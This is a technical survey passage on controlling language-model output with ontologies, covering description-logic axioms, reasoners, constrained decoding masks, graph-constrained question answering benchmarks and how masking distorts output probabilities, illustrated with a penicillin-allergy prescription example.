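# Steering language models with ontologies: rules in prompts, in training and in checks, and how reliably they control the output

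## What ontologies are and where their rules can enter a language model

In computer science, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things that exist in a domain and the relations that can hold between them. It is written in logic, so a program can work out what follows from it and detect when two statements contradict each other. A large language model, by contrast, produces text by repeatedly estimating which fragment of text is likely to come next, and nothing in that procedure makes the output obey a rule.

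Researchers combine ontologies with language models in the hope that the ontology can supply the rules and the model the language. *Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies* (Monti, Kutz and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal as steering a model so that it stays in, or at least close to, the space of correct answers. How well that can work depends on where the rules enter and on what "correct" means.

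### Facts, classes and axioms

The smallest unit is the triple, a fact written as subject, relation and object, such as "Dublin, located in, Ireland". A knowledge graph is a store of triples, often millions of them. Wikidata and the protein database UniProt are public examples, and people query both in SPARQL, the standard language for such graphs.

An ontology adds general statements, or axioms, about classes, which are sets of things of one kind (drugs, patients, cities). A subclass axiom places one class inside another. A domain axiom fixes the class of a relation's subject, and a range axiom fixes the class of its object. *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (Allemang and Sequeda, 2024) gives an insurance example in which the relation "sold by agent" has policies as its domain and agents as its range, so the policy goes on the left and the agent on the right. A disjointness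 axiom states that two classes share no members, for instance that no person is a city.

Most ontologies use description logic, a family of logics less expressive than full predicate logic. This restriction keeps the usual questions about a description-logic ontology decidable, as Monti and colleagues note, which means that a program can always answer them in finite time. Description logic also underlies the Web Ontology Language (OWL), the standard file format for ontologies.

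A medical example shows how the parts fit together. Amoxicillin is a penicillin. A patient with a penicillin allergy must not be prescribed penicillins. Ann has this allergy, and her doctor has prescribed amoxicillin.

| In description logic | In English |
|---|---|
| Amoxicillin ⊑ Penicillin | Every amoxicillin product is a penicillin. |
| PenicillinAllergic ⊑ ∀hasPrescriptionFor.¬Penicillin | A patient with a penicillin allergy has prescriptions only for things that are not penicillins. |
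| PenicillinAllergic(ann) | Ann is a patient with a penicillin allergy. |
| hasPrescriptionFor(ann, d1) | Ann has a prescription for item d1. |
| Amoxicillin(d1) | Item d1 is an amoxicillin product. |

The sign ⊑ means "is a subclass of", ¬ means "not", and ∀r.C means "things related by r only to members of C". In ordinary predicate logic, the allergy rule would be written ∀x∀y ((PenicillinAllergic(x) ∧ hasPrescriptionFor(x, y)) → ¬Penicillin(y)). The top two rows are axioms, and the other three are facts, each of which a knowledge graph could store as a triple.

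The hospital's rule is about what Ann *may* receive, but standard description logic has no operator for permission. The axiom instead describes a world in which no such prescription exists. If a doctor writes one by mistake, the record contradicts the axioms.

### What a reasoner does

A reasoner is a program that derives what follows from an ontology; HermiT and Pellet are two well-known ones. Its most important job here is the consistency check, which asks whether all the statements can be true together. For Ann they cannot:

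1. Item d1 is an amoxicillin product, and every amoxicillin product is a penicillin. So d1 is a penicillin: Penicillin(d1).
2. Ann has a penicillin allergy, so everything she has a prescription for is something other than a penicillin.
3. Ann has a prescription for d1. So d1 is not a penicillin: ¬Penicillin(d1).
4. Penicillin(d1) and ¬Penicillin(d1) cannot both hold, and the reasoner reports an inconsistency.

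The derivation uses all five statements, and deleting any one of them removes the contradiction. Logicians call such a group of statements a minimal inconsistent set. It explains the contradiction well because it is short and complete, but logic alone cannot show where the error is. The doctor may have made a mistake, a clerk may have entered the wrong drug code, or Ann may have no allergy.

Reasoners also classify, which means they work out the whole hierarchy of classes, including relationships that nobody wrote down. If an ontology states that amoxicillin is a penicillin and that every penicillin is a drug, the reasoner infers that amoxicillin is a drug. It also finds classes that can never have a member, such as "patients with a penicillin allergy and a prescription for amoxicillin" in this example. This result follows from the axioms alone, without data about any particular patient.

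The third service is entailment, which checks whether a given statement follows from the ontology. It now follows that d1 is a drug, but not that Ann is allergic to amoxicillin. Any reader would assume she is, but the axioms concern prescriptions and contain nothing about allergies to particular products.

### Two readings of the same axiom

OWL axioms mostly don't reject bad data, though newcomers tend to expect them to. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) uses the example of a domain axiom that whatever has a birth date is a person. If a graph lists Dublin as a city and gives it a birth date, an OWL reasoner reports no error and infers that Dublin is also a person.

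Under this open-world reading, anything left unstated may still be true. Nothing so far rules out that Dublin is both a city and a person, so the axiom just adds a conclusion. The reasoner finds a contradiction only when the ontology also contains the disjointness axiom Person ⊓ City ⊑ ⊥ (nothing is both a person and a city).

The closed-world reading treats anything the data do not state as missing. The data do not list Dublin as a person, so the birth date fails the test, with or without a disjointness axiom. Data validation software usually works this way, and the web standards body W3C has a separate language, SHACL, for writing such tests. Orzechowski and colleagues call a violation on both readings a "contradiction" and a violation on only the closed-world reading a "mismatch".

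The difference could harm Ann if her record lists a prescription for item d1 but omits what d1 contains. Under the open-world reading, the reasoner concludes that d1 is not a penicillin, because Ann has the allergy and the rule is that patients with it have no prescriptions for penicillins. The inference is valid, but on a hospital ward it would be falsely reassuring. A closed-world check would flag d1 until somebody recorded its contents.

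Published ontologies are rarely complete, which is a problem for closed-world checks. Orzechowski and colleagues cite a crawl of public linked data in which 14.3% of triples used properties that none of the crawled vocabularies defined. A check that accepted only declared properties would reject every correct answer that used one of these undefined properties.

Allemang and Sequeda compromise with a check that treats two classes as disjoint unless the ontology makes one a subclass of the other. They concede that OWL does not guarantee this, but argue that even well-kept ontologies omit many disjointness axioms known to be true. The assumption seems reasonable for an insurance company's data, where nothing is both an agent and a policy. It is riskier where classes overlap and nobody has recorded it. A report that an output "violates the ontology" means little unless we know which reading the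 check used.

### How a language model picks its words

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Luan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation*, set out the standard loop. The model takes all the tokens so far and computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

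P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. Because an exponential is never zero, every token has a nonzero probability at every step unless something outside the model sets it to zero.

The prompt is the text the loop starts with, which can include instructions, background documents and the user's question. Changing the prompt changes the scores but not the model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns tokens into scores.

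Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, adjusting its weights so that the wanted text becomes more probable. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that takes less and is now common. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model.

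A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size Hu and colleagues cite for GPT-3, has about 151 million entries. Using thin matrices of rank 4 instead leaves only 98,304 numbers to train. For GPT-3 as a whole, adapting two kinds of matrix at that rank cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Both methods make text like the examples more likely, but neither gives the model an explicit rule.

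### Four places where a rule can enter

*Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of bringing knowledge graphs to language models and sorts them by when they apply: enriching the training data, changing the model's design, adapting a finished model, retrieving facts while the model answers, and correcting its text afterwards. The list omits constrained decoding, which limits the tokens a model may choose and matters a good deal for rules, as opposed to facts. If we add it and treat the training stages as one, rules can enter at four points: the prompt, the training data, the decoding step, and a check on the finished answer.

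**Prompt text.** The doctor's software pastes the axioms and Ann's record in front of the request, either in formal notation or in English. Orzechowski and colleagues, for example, list the classes and their hierarchy first, then domains and ranges, then disjointness and labels, within a fixed token budget. No reasoner runs, so the model itself has to infer that amoxicillin is a penicillin and therefore should not be given to Ann. The pasted rules only shift the model's probabilities.

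A good current model would very likely get this case right. That would not prove that it had used the rule, because its training text must have contained the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin many times. An invented drug with an invented name would be a better test. A large ontology may also not fit in the prompt, and then someone has to decide which axioms matter before the model answers.

**Training data.** Before the model is used, a reasoner could sort thousands of example prescriptions into those that fit the patient's record and those that contradict it, and the model could be fine-tuned on the labeled text. The prompt would then include a control label, a tag naming the class the output should belong to. *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models* (Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin, 2026) applies this method to levels of English and emotional tone. A reasoner infers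 which class the next reply should have, and a model trained with LoRA on text between class labels then generates a reply intended to fit that class.

In their design, the ontology guarantees that the system requests the right label at the right moment, so the only thing left to test is whether the model can produce matching text. Training might teach the model to avoid penicillins for allergic patients in general, but Ann's allergy may have entered the record yesterday, so it still has to reach the model through the prompt. If the hospital changes a rule, someone has to retrain the model.

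**Constrained decoding.** Now the model fills in a form with a field for the drug. Before it starts, a reasoner checks each drug on the hospital's list and removes any that would contradict Ann's record, including amoxicillin. Software turns the remaining names into a grammar and, at every step, sets to zero the probability of any token that cannot lead to one of them.

Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, illustrate the mechanism with a toy vocabulary of five strings, "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1", and a pattern that accepts only decimal numbers. At the start, the software blocks "A". Once the model has generated ".2", the software also blocks "." and ".2", since a number cannot have two decimal points. On Ann's form, it would block a token such as "amox" in the same way, so random sampling could not select it.

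The guarantee covers only that field, so if the form has a comments box, the model can still write "the same antibiotic as last winter" there. The two readings of axioms also matter here, because someone must decide how the software treats a drug that the ontology doesn't describe fully. If the software blocks only drugs that are provably penicillins, it will let an undescribed penicillin through. If it allows only drugs that are provably not penicillins, it will block doxycycline, a good alternative, unless an axiom in the ontology makes doxycycline and penicillins disjoint.

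**A check on the finished answer.** Suppose the model, writing freely, produces "Ann should take amoxicillin for seven days." In the workflow that Monti and colleagues propose, one program translates the sentence into logic, and a reasoner tests whether the result is consistent with the ontology. Here it is inconsistent, for the reasons derived above, so another program translates the minimal inconsistent set back into English and sends it to the model as an objection, and the loop repeats. The paper reports no experiment. Because the workflow treats the model as a black box, it also works with commercial models whose weights and token scores are inaccessible.

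Monti and colleagues motivate the loop with an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token has a probability p of leaving the space of correct answers, an answer of n tokens stays inside it with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. For p = 0.001 and n = 500, this probability is about 61%. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a wrong step, which poorly describes current models that revise their own reasoning. A check is still useful because a fluent answer of any length can contradict the record.

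Translation into logic is the least reliable step. If the model misspells the drug's name and the translator creates a new class called "Amoxicilin", the reasoner has no rules for that class, and the answer passes. Allemang and Sequeda avoid this problem by checking database queries, which are already formal. In one of their examples, the user wants all the policies that an agent sold, but the model's query puts the agent where the policy belongs. The check explains that the relation's domain is policies while the query's subject is an agent, and the model receives this explanation with a request to rewrite the query.

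A check can itself be wrong, and two rates describe how accurate it is. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers it flags. Both are needed because a check that flags every answer has a perfect catch rate but doesn't separate wrong answers from correct ones.

### What "control" can mean

Claims that a method "controls" a model's output conflate producing the right form, agreeing with the ontology, and giving a true answer to the question. Researchers often report compliance, the share of outputs that satisfy a given rule, but this figure measures something different in each of the three cases.

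The form of a model's output is the easiest part to control. Willard and Louf asked GPT-2 medium, a small model, what year Noam Chomsky was born. Without a constraint, it produced rambling text that mentioned 1895. With a constraint that allowed only four-digit years beginning with 19, it produced 1952, which has the right form but is wrong, since Chomsky was born in 1928.

Later measurements show the same gap, though they all concern data formats such as JSON rather than ontologies. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, ran five small models on 14 tasks. Constrained decoding brought all five to 100% valid form, from as low as 78.6%, and often improved the content too, for example by forcing prices to be numbers. But when a task called for a web search and an email, the smallest model produced only the search, with or without the constraint.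 The format required at least one action, so the search alone satisfied it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. The constraint did not improve correctness for the Llama and Mistral models tested, whose calls were already well formed. For Qwen3-8B, it raised valid form by 15.5 percentage points and correctness by 5.5.

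A constraint can even make the content worse. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid whether the prompt described the format or the decoder enforced it, but the share that were right fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48.0% with enforcement. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute booking, which calendar software would accept. Models this small have little spare capacity, so the size of the loss can't be assumed to hold for large models.

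Requiring output to agree with the ontology is a stronger demand than any requirement on format, because it rules out amoxicillin for Ann. But output that agrees with the ontology can still be wrong if the axioms or the patient's record are wrong. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (Elkhalifa, Devey and colleagues, 2026) reports that about one in ten hospital patients has a penicillin allergy on record, and that fewer than one in ten of those entries reflects a real, clinically significant allergy. Of the five statements that produced Ann's contradiction, the statement that she is allergic is therefore the most likely to be false. A system that enforced the ontology perfectly would deny many patients like her a suitable drug, and the paper links such records to broader-spectrum antibiotics, more infections and longer hospital stays.

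If the record also showed that Ann had taken amoxicillin last year without trouble, a doctor would start to doubt the allergy, but a standard reasoner would keep its original conclusion because in description logic extra facts never cancel a conclusion. Someone has to delete the old entry. Elkhalifa and colleagues regard whether software may do so as a question of governance as much as technology.

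The axioms can also be too weak. For confirmed allergies, *Drug allergy* (Jeimy, Wong and colleagues, 2025) recommends alternatives with unrelated chemical structures and advises doctors to consider cross-reactivity, where a patient who reacts to one drug also reacts to a related one. Ann's ontology excludes only penicillins, so a related drug that could also cause a reaction would pass.

An answer can also fit a sound ontology but fail to answer the question. Paracetamol is not a penicillin, so a prescription for it contradicts none of Ann's axioms, but it will not cure a bacterial chest infection. Orzechowski and colleagues give a database example in which someone asks who founded Dublin and the model writes a query that returns the people born there. The query passes every check because people have birthplaces and Dublin is a place, so all the classes fit.

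Conversely, a true answer can have the wrong form. When only the prompt described the format, Ray's small models gave the right answer to two-step arithmetic problems 32.2% of the time, but gave it in a usable object only 3.3% of the time. A true answer can also contradict the ontology, as recommending amoxicillin would if it were the best drug for Ann and her allergy entry were a mistake.

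## Theory: what can be guaranteed when rules limit the words a model may choose

Constrained decoding is the only one of the four methods that makes a forbidden output impossible. The proof is short and holds for any language model. But the guarantee covers strings of tokens, not their meaning, and enforcing it distorts how often the model produces each allowed output.

### The mask and its guarantee

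Let L be the set of outputs that a rule allows, for instance the names of all the drugs that a reasoner has cleared for Ann. A piece of text is a viable prefix if some member of L begins with it. At every step, the software takes the text so far, x, and gives each token w in the vocabulary a mask value:

m(w | x) = 1 if x followed by w is a viable prefix, otherwise 0

The end token has to meet a stricter condition: its value is 1 only if x is already a complete member of L. The software then multiplies the model's probabilities P by the mask and rescales them so that they sum to one:

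Q(w | x) = P(w | x) · m(w | x) / Σ_v P(v | x) · m(v | x)

Generation starts from an empty text, which is a viable prefix as long as L has any members. If x is a viable prefix, some member of L begins with x. If that member is x itself, the mask allows the end token. Otherwise, the mask allows the member's next token after x. So the mask always allows at least one token. Adding any allowed token other than the end token gives another viable prefix, so the same reasoning applies at the next step. Generation can finish only with the end token, which the mask allows only when the text is in L, so every completed output is in L.

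The proof relies only on the fact that the model's softmax never gives a token zero probability, so the guarantee is the same for a badly trained model as for a good one.

The guarantee covers only completed outputs, because a length limit can cut the model off halfway and leave only a prefix. The software must also compute the mask correctly, which is hard because tokens don't line up with the units of the rule. One token may cover five letters of a name and stop in the middle. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) describes the task as finding, at each point in a partly written name, which of 32,000 to 262,000 tokens could continue it. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that some published implementations block tokens they should allow, and some never finish preparing a simple grammar.

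Whoever applies the mask also needs the model's probabilities at each step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) ruled out OpenAI's models for this reason. With a commercial model, the company that runs it has to apply the mask.

### Turning a knowledge graph into a mask

The list of drugs on Ann's form is a small L. Two systems from 2024 use a much larger L, made of paths through a knowledge graph. Both answer questions from the graph and make the model write out the facts that lead to its answer.

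Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, store the paths in a prefix tree, or trie, in which strings that begin alike share a branch until they differ. They call it a KG-Trie. The system, GCR for short, works as follows:

1. The software finds the entities that the question mentions and collects every path of up to two steps that starts from them.
2. It writes each path as a line of text, such as "Alice → married to → Bob → father of → Charlie".
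3. It splits the lines into tokens and stores them in the trie.
4. When the model opens a path with a special marker, the mask allows only tokens that continue a branch of the trie. After the closing marker, the mask lifts and the model writes a candidate answer freely.

The model produces ten paths with candidate answers, and a second, general-purpose model reads them and writes the final answer without any mask. Preparing the trie takes about 0.28 seconds per question. But the number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so indexing long chains of facts soon takes a lot of computation.

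*Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds the mask as the model writes. It requires a "well-formed chain" of triples, in which every triple exists in the graph and shares an entity with the question or with an earlier triple. At first, the mask allows only triples that contain an entity from the question. Each time the model completes a triple, the software adds the triples that contain either of its entities. In one example, after the model writes the film title "Blue Hawaii", the mask allows only two relations, one about the actors and one about the filming location. The model can comment freely between triples. Its prompt contains the graph and three worked examples, and it needs no fine-tuning.

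Both masks enforce stored facts, not axioms. They would stop a model from naming a prescription that is not in Ann's record, but neither would derive that amoxicillin is a penicillin unless the graph contained that link.

### What the graph masks achieved

Luo and colleagues tested GCR on two sets of questions about Freebase, a large general knowledge graph. WebQSP contains mostly simple questions, and CWQ contains more complex ones. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the paths, and a second model wrote the final answer. GCR found a correct answer for 92.6% of WebQSP questions with ChatGPT as the second model, and for 75.8% of CWQ questions with GPT-4o-mini. The best of the 22 baselines, which included language models alone, graph neural networks and systems that retrieve facts first, reached 90.7% on WebQSP and 69.5% on CWQ. All of these models are now much weaker than the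 best current ones, so the comparisons within each experiment are more informative than the absolute scores.

The most useful comparison is with the same model without the mask. On WebQSP, it gave fewer correct answers. On CWQ, which has harder questions, the share of correct answers hardly changed, but only 48.1% of them came with a path that exists in the graph, compared with 100% under the mask. When asked where the football player JaMarcus Russell was from, the unmasked model wrote a path giving his birthplace as Tampa, then correctly answered Mobile, Alabama. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, conclude from this result that following valid paths and answering correctly are different properties.

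Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the mask more cleanly by giving three small models the same prompt with and without the mask. They added a third dataset, 2WikiMultihop, in which every question requires several facts.

| Correct answers, without → with the mask | WebQSP | CWQ | 2WikiMultihop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.9% → 91.1% | 72.1% → 75.6% | 80.9% → 84.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1% → 90.3% | 67.5% → 70.8% | 80.0% → 82.3% |
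| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.2% → 92.7% | 71.4% → 73.8% | 80.0% → 83.0% |

The mask improved results in all nine cases, by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. On 2WikiMultihop, 11% to 20% of the triples that models wrote without the mask broke the rules of a well-formed chain, and none did with it. With the mask and slightly wider search, Decoding on Graphs beat the other baselines, which included trained retrievers, step-by-step prompting and a model trained on structured data.

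Li and colleagues removed questions whose graph did not contain the answer, because the models tended to answer those from memory. That left 2,617 CWQ questions, whereas Luo and colleagues tested on 3,531. Li and colleagues' scores therefore measure how well a model reasons when the graph contains the answer, which users cannot count on.

Better facts also helped more than the mask did. When Li and colleagues replaced the full graph with a smaller one chosen by a trained retriever, Llama's score on CWQ rose from 76.1% to 84.7%. But the retriever had been trained on Freebase questions, and it slightly lowered the scores on WebQSP.

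Later work has extended these masks or moved away from them. Liu and colleagues describe OntGQA, which restricts paths to types and relations that fit an ontology and so comes closest to enforcing axioms. They also describe Conformal Path Reasoning, which returns a set of paths with a statistical guarantee of coverage. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) reran GCR on a new benchmark and criticized the resources needed to index every path up to a fixed length, since many of the benchmark's questions need longer paths. Other researchers train the model to find good paths, using example paths in *KG-TRACES* (2025) and rewards for exploring the graph in *Explore-on-Graph* (2026).

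### Why masking distorts the model's choices

A user who adds a rule probably wants the model's usual behavior with the forbidden outputs removed. *AdapTrack* (2025) states this as a condition on ratios. If the model produces one valid output twice as often as another, it should still do so under the rule. Token-by-token masking does not preserve these ratios.

Suppose the vocabulary splits "amoxicillin" into "am" and "oxicillin". The mask rules out amoxicillin for Ann, but it can't block "am", because amikacin is on the cleared list and also starts with "am". Amikacin is an injected antibiotic that doctors mostly keep for serious infections. The model gives "am" a probability of 0.9, almost entirely because of amoxicillin, and continues from "am" to amikacin only 1% of the time. It gives the remaining 0.1 to doxycycline.

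| Drug | Model without a rule | Model's distribution given the rule | Step-by-step masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| Amikacin | 0.009 | 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 0.08 | 0.9 |
| Doxycycline | 0.100 | 0.100 / 0.109 ≈ 0.92 | 0.1 |

The two valid drugs have a combined probability of 0.109. Dividing each drug's probability by this figure gives the true conditional distribution, in which doxycycline has a probability of 92%. The masked system chooses "am" nine times out of ten, finds "oxicillin" blocked, and must continue to amikacin. It therefore prescribes amikacin about eleven times as often as it should, although each of these prescriptions satisfies the ontology.

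Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the general formula. Let c(x) be the probability that the model, continuing from x without a mask, would end up with a valid output. The correct probability of the next token is then

P(w | x, rule) = P(w | x) · c(xw) / Σ_v P(v | x) · c(xv)

Masking replaces c with 1 wherever it is above zero. In Ann's case, c("am") is 0.01, and the mask treats it as 1.

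Park and colleagues also measured the effect in Mixtral, an open model. When asked for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, Mixtral produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, after which it could only complete 00000, and the share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) applies the same grammar to a hypothetical model that assigns every allowed string the same probability. The string 00000 should then appear in 1 of 17 outputs, but masking produces it in half of them.

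Masking is harmless when c is the same for every token the mask allows, because c then cancels out of the formula. This is nearly the case when the model would almost always obey the rule anyway, since c is then close to 1 everywhere. It therefore makes sense to state a rule in the prompt even when a mask enforces it, so that the mask has less to correct.

### Ways to correct the distortion

The simplest remedy is rejection sampling, in which the model writes without a mask and tries again whenever the output is invalid. This gives exactly the right distribution, and in Ann's case it would take about nine attempts on average (1/0.109). It is useless for a rule that the model satisfies once in a million attempts, because each valid output would take about a million attempts on average.

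Park and colleagues propose a method called ASAp, which learns from its own samples. Its first output for Ann would be the same as with plain masking, probably amikacin. The software then records that 99% of the probability after "am" led to a blocked token. It lowers its estimate of c("am") from 1 to 0.01, and its second output has the correct 92% chance of being doxycycline. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values. A hospital that needs only one prescription gains nothing, because the first output is no better than with plain masking.

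ASAp can also converge slowly. The experiments used 36 problems, with 2,000 samples for each from the open model Mistral-7B. On one programming problem, 1,588 of the ASAp samples were correct, compared with 12 under plain masking. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 correct samples, compared with 363 under masking. Overall, the two methods solved almost the same problems.

Later methods differ mainly in what they do after reaching a blocked token. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that plain masking goes back one token and ASAp goes back to the beginning, and proposes going back a random distance in between. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) returns to rejection sampling but records which beginnings have failed, so it wastes fewer attempts while keeping the distribution exact.

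Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, estimate c in advance, so that even the first output benefits. Their system, Ctrl-G, trains a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. A hidden Markov model is a much simpler model of text that moves between a fixed number of internal states and emits a token from each. The user writes the rule as a finite automaton, a device that reads tokens one by one, changes state after each, and accepts or rejects the text at the end. The two fit together so that a program can add up the probability of every accepted continuation without listing them all. Ctrl-G then chooses the next token by

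P(w | x, rule) ∝ P_LM(w | x) · P_HMM(rule satisfied | xw)

The guarantee holds even if the hidden Markov model imitates the language model poorly, as long as its estimate is zero exactly where no valid continuation exists. A poor imitation changes only how probability is divided among valid outputs. If the hidden Markov model put c("am") at 0.02 instead of 0.01, doxycycline would still get 85%.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the rule that a sentence must end in "in the park". A masking tool produced a rambling text with the phrase added at the end, while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park". The computation needed grows with the size of the automaton and the square of the number of hidden states, so rules with very large automata would be slow to apply. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) extends the approach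 to pushdown automata, which can also handle nested structures such as matching brackets.

### Does masking harm reasoning?

The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from small or old models. In Ray's calendar test, enforcing a format nearly halved the share of correct entries, but in Li and colleagues' experiments, a mask improved accuracy every time. One plausible explanation for the difference is that their mask applies only inside triples, so the model can reason freely between them. It may also help that the mask blocks false facts as well as bad formatting. Nobody in these studies tested this explanation directly.

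In *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, Mousavi and Termehchy (2023) compared prompting and masking on the same task. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had to write a sentence containing three to five given keywords or their inflected forms. They measured quality by ROUGE-L, which scores overlap with sentences written by people.

| How the rule reached the model | All keywords used | ROUGE-L (of 100) | Seconds per sentence |
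|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt for compliance | 38.9% | 29.6 | 1.5 |
| Hard mask alone | 100% | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| Hard mask and prompt, best quality | 100% | 28.6 | 30.0 |
| Soft penalty and prompt, best compliance | 83.4% | 36.5 | 5.3 |

The hard mask achieved full compliance, but the text was worse and took much longer to generate. Part of the loss in quality arose because the model had no prompt indicating what to write. Adding the prompt recovered most of that loss, as the theory predicts. The soft penalty, which lowers the score of sentences that lack a keyword but forbids nothing, produced better text than any hard mask but failed one time in six.

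The loss can be avoided. On the same benchmark, Ctrl-G reached 100% compliance with the even older GPT-2 large and scored higher on most measures of text quality than earlier methods for that model. Current models would certainly use the keywords more reliably when simply asked. For a simple rule like this one, a mask is therefore useful less for raising average compliance than for situations where even one violation is too many.

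### What a mask cannot guarantee

A path can exist in the graph but be irrelevant to the question. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, GCR followed a real path through the offices she had held and answered "Queensland" instead of the correct answer, South Brisbane.

Luo and colleagues' comparison of path-writing models shows how much accuracy depends on the relevance of the paths. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose the paths under the mask without fine-tuning, the complete system answered 28% of WebQSP questions correctly. With the same model fine-tuned, it answered 93%. The mask ensured that every path was real in both cases. ChatGPT, which wrote the final answers, scored 59% without the graph, so real but irrelevant facts seem to have lowered its accuracy.

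The graph can also be incomplete or wrong. Luo and colleagues say that GCR has "zero hallucination", but they mean that it produces only paths that are in the graph, and they acknowledge that graphs contain errors. When asked who plays Ken Barlow in the television series *Coronation Street*, GCR answered "Ken Barlow", because the graph did not contain the actor. A mask makes this problem worse if L has no member that means "the graph does not contain the answer", because the model must then pick another member. Ann's form needs an option such as "no suitable drug on this list" for the same reason.

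The most fundamental limit is that a mask can do little to enforce rules about the meaning of free text. Suppose a model writing freely has reached "Ann should take amoxicillin". A mask would have to block the last token if no acceptable text could begin this way, but the sentence might continue "only if a test shows that her allergy entry is wrong". Almost any beginning can still lead to an acceptable text, so the mask value is 1 for nearly every token and the mask blocks almost nothing. The rule can then be enforced only by allowing or blocking the end token. This amounts to checking the finished answer, which requires translating free text into logic.

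Mousavi and Termehchy also describe practical obstacles. The software has to recognize every mention of an entity, whatever words the model uses for it, and the two parts of a violation can be a paragraph apart. A domain may have many rules, and the software would need to test them all while the user waits. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) similarly notes that style and safety have no simple logical definition and depend on the text as a whole. Its method steers the model by estimating the probability that a text will have such a property, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

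Axioms are much easier to enforce if the model writes triples instead of sentences. In description logic, adding facts never cancels a conclusion, so once a set of triples contradicts the ontology, no further triples can fix it. Software can therefore run a reasoner on each candidate triple and block any that would cause a contradiction. If the record is consistent at the start and the model may stop after any triple, the model never gets stuck, and the finished set is always consistent with the ontology.

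This argument works only under the open-world reading. Under the closed-world reading, a birth date for Dublin fails the test until another triple states that Dublin is a person, so a later triple can repair an earlier failure. The mask would have to allow the birth date and block the end token until the missing triple appears.

### Do errors pile up with length?

LeCun gives the chance of a correct answer as (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of an error at each token and n is the number of tokens. This implies that a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong without outside help. Monti and colleagues concede that results can still be good when p is small and the answer is short, which is partly why they prompt the model for short answers.

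The formula assumes the risk is the same at every token, regardless of what came before, but in real text it varies. In "Ann should take doxycycline for seven days", the drug and the duration are risky choices and most of the other words are not. If only k of the n tokens carry a risk p, the answer is correct with probability (1 − p)^k, and k may grow much more slowly than the text. With p = 0.001, a 5,000-token answer has a 0.7% chance of being correct if every token is risky, but a 95% chance if only 50 are.

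Allowing for recovery changes the result too. Suppose that a model on the right track leaves it with probability p at each token, and that a model on the wrong track returns with probability r. The probability of being on the right track after n tokens is then

r/(p + r) + p/(p + r) · (1 − p − r)^n

Setting r = 0 recovers (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001 and r = 0.01, the probability levels off at about 91% as the text grows. Whether this is the right measure depends on the use. If a model corrects itself in its notes and then states the right drug, that is good enough when the doctor sees only the final line, but not when every sentence has to be true.

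There is evidence that such recovery happens. Liu and colleagues describe Plan-on-Graph, a system in which the model reviews its path through a knowledge graph and can turn back. Removing this review lowered accuracy on all three datasets tested. The argument is therefore a poor prediction of how language models behave in general, although it is right that errors accumulate when nothing detects them.

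A correct mask reduces p to zero only for the error of leaving L, so the output stays in L with probability 1 at any length. Plain masking can prevent the model from recovering from other kinds of error. Once the model has written "am" on Ann's form, it can't go back, and the only word it can complete is "amikacin".

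## Diagnostic tests: can models apply formal rules they are given as text?

Without a mask to enforce the rules, the model has to work out what they imply. Putting axioms in a prompt and answering a wrong output with a reasoner's objection both depend on this ability. Monti and colleagues, who proposed such objections, conceded in 2024 that models handle logic poorly, especially negation. Researchers can test this directly by giving a model some rules and asking what follows, with no wider task. Results from such tests partly supported the claim for the models of 2024, but results from the best models since then contradict it, at least on short problems.

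### Syntax, subclass chains and disjointness

*Can Large Language Models Understand DL-Lite Ontologies?* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested three models that are now old. DL-Lite is a family of small description logics that can express subclasses, disjointness and the existence of a relation. It has no "only", so it cannot express Ann's allergy rule.

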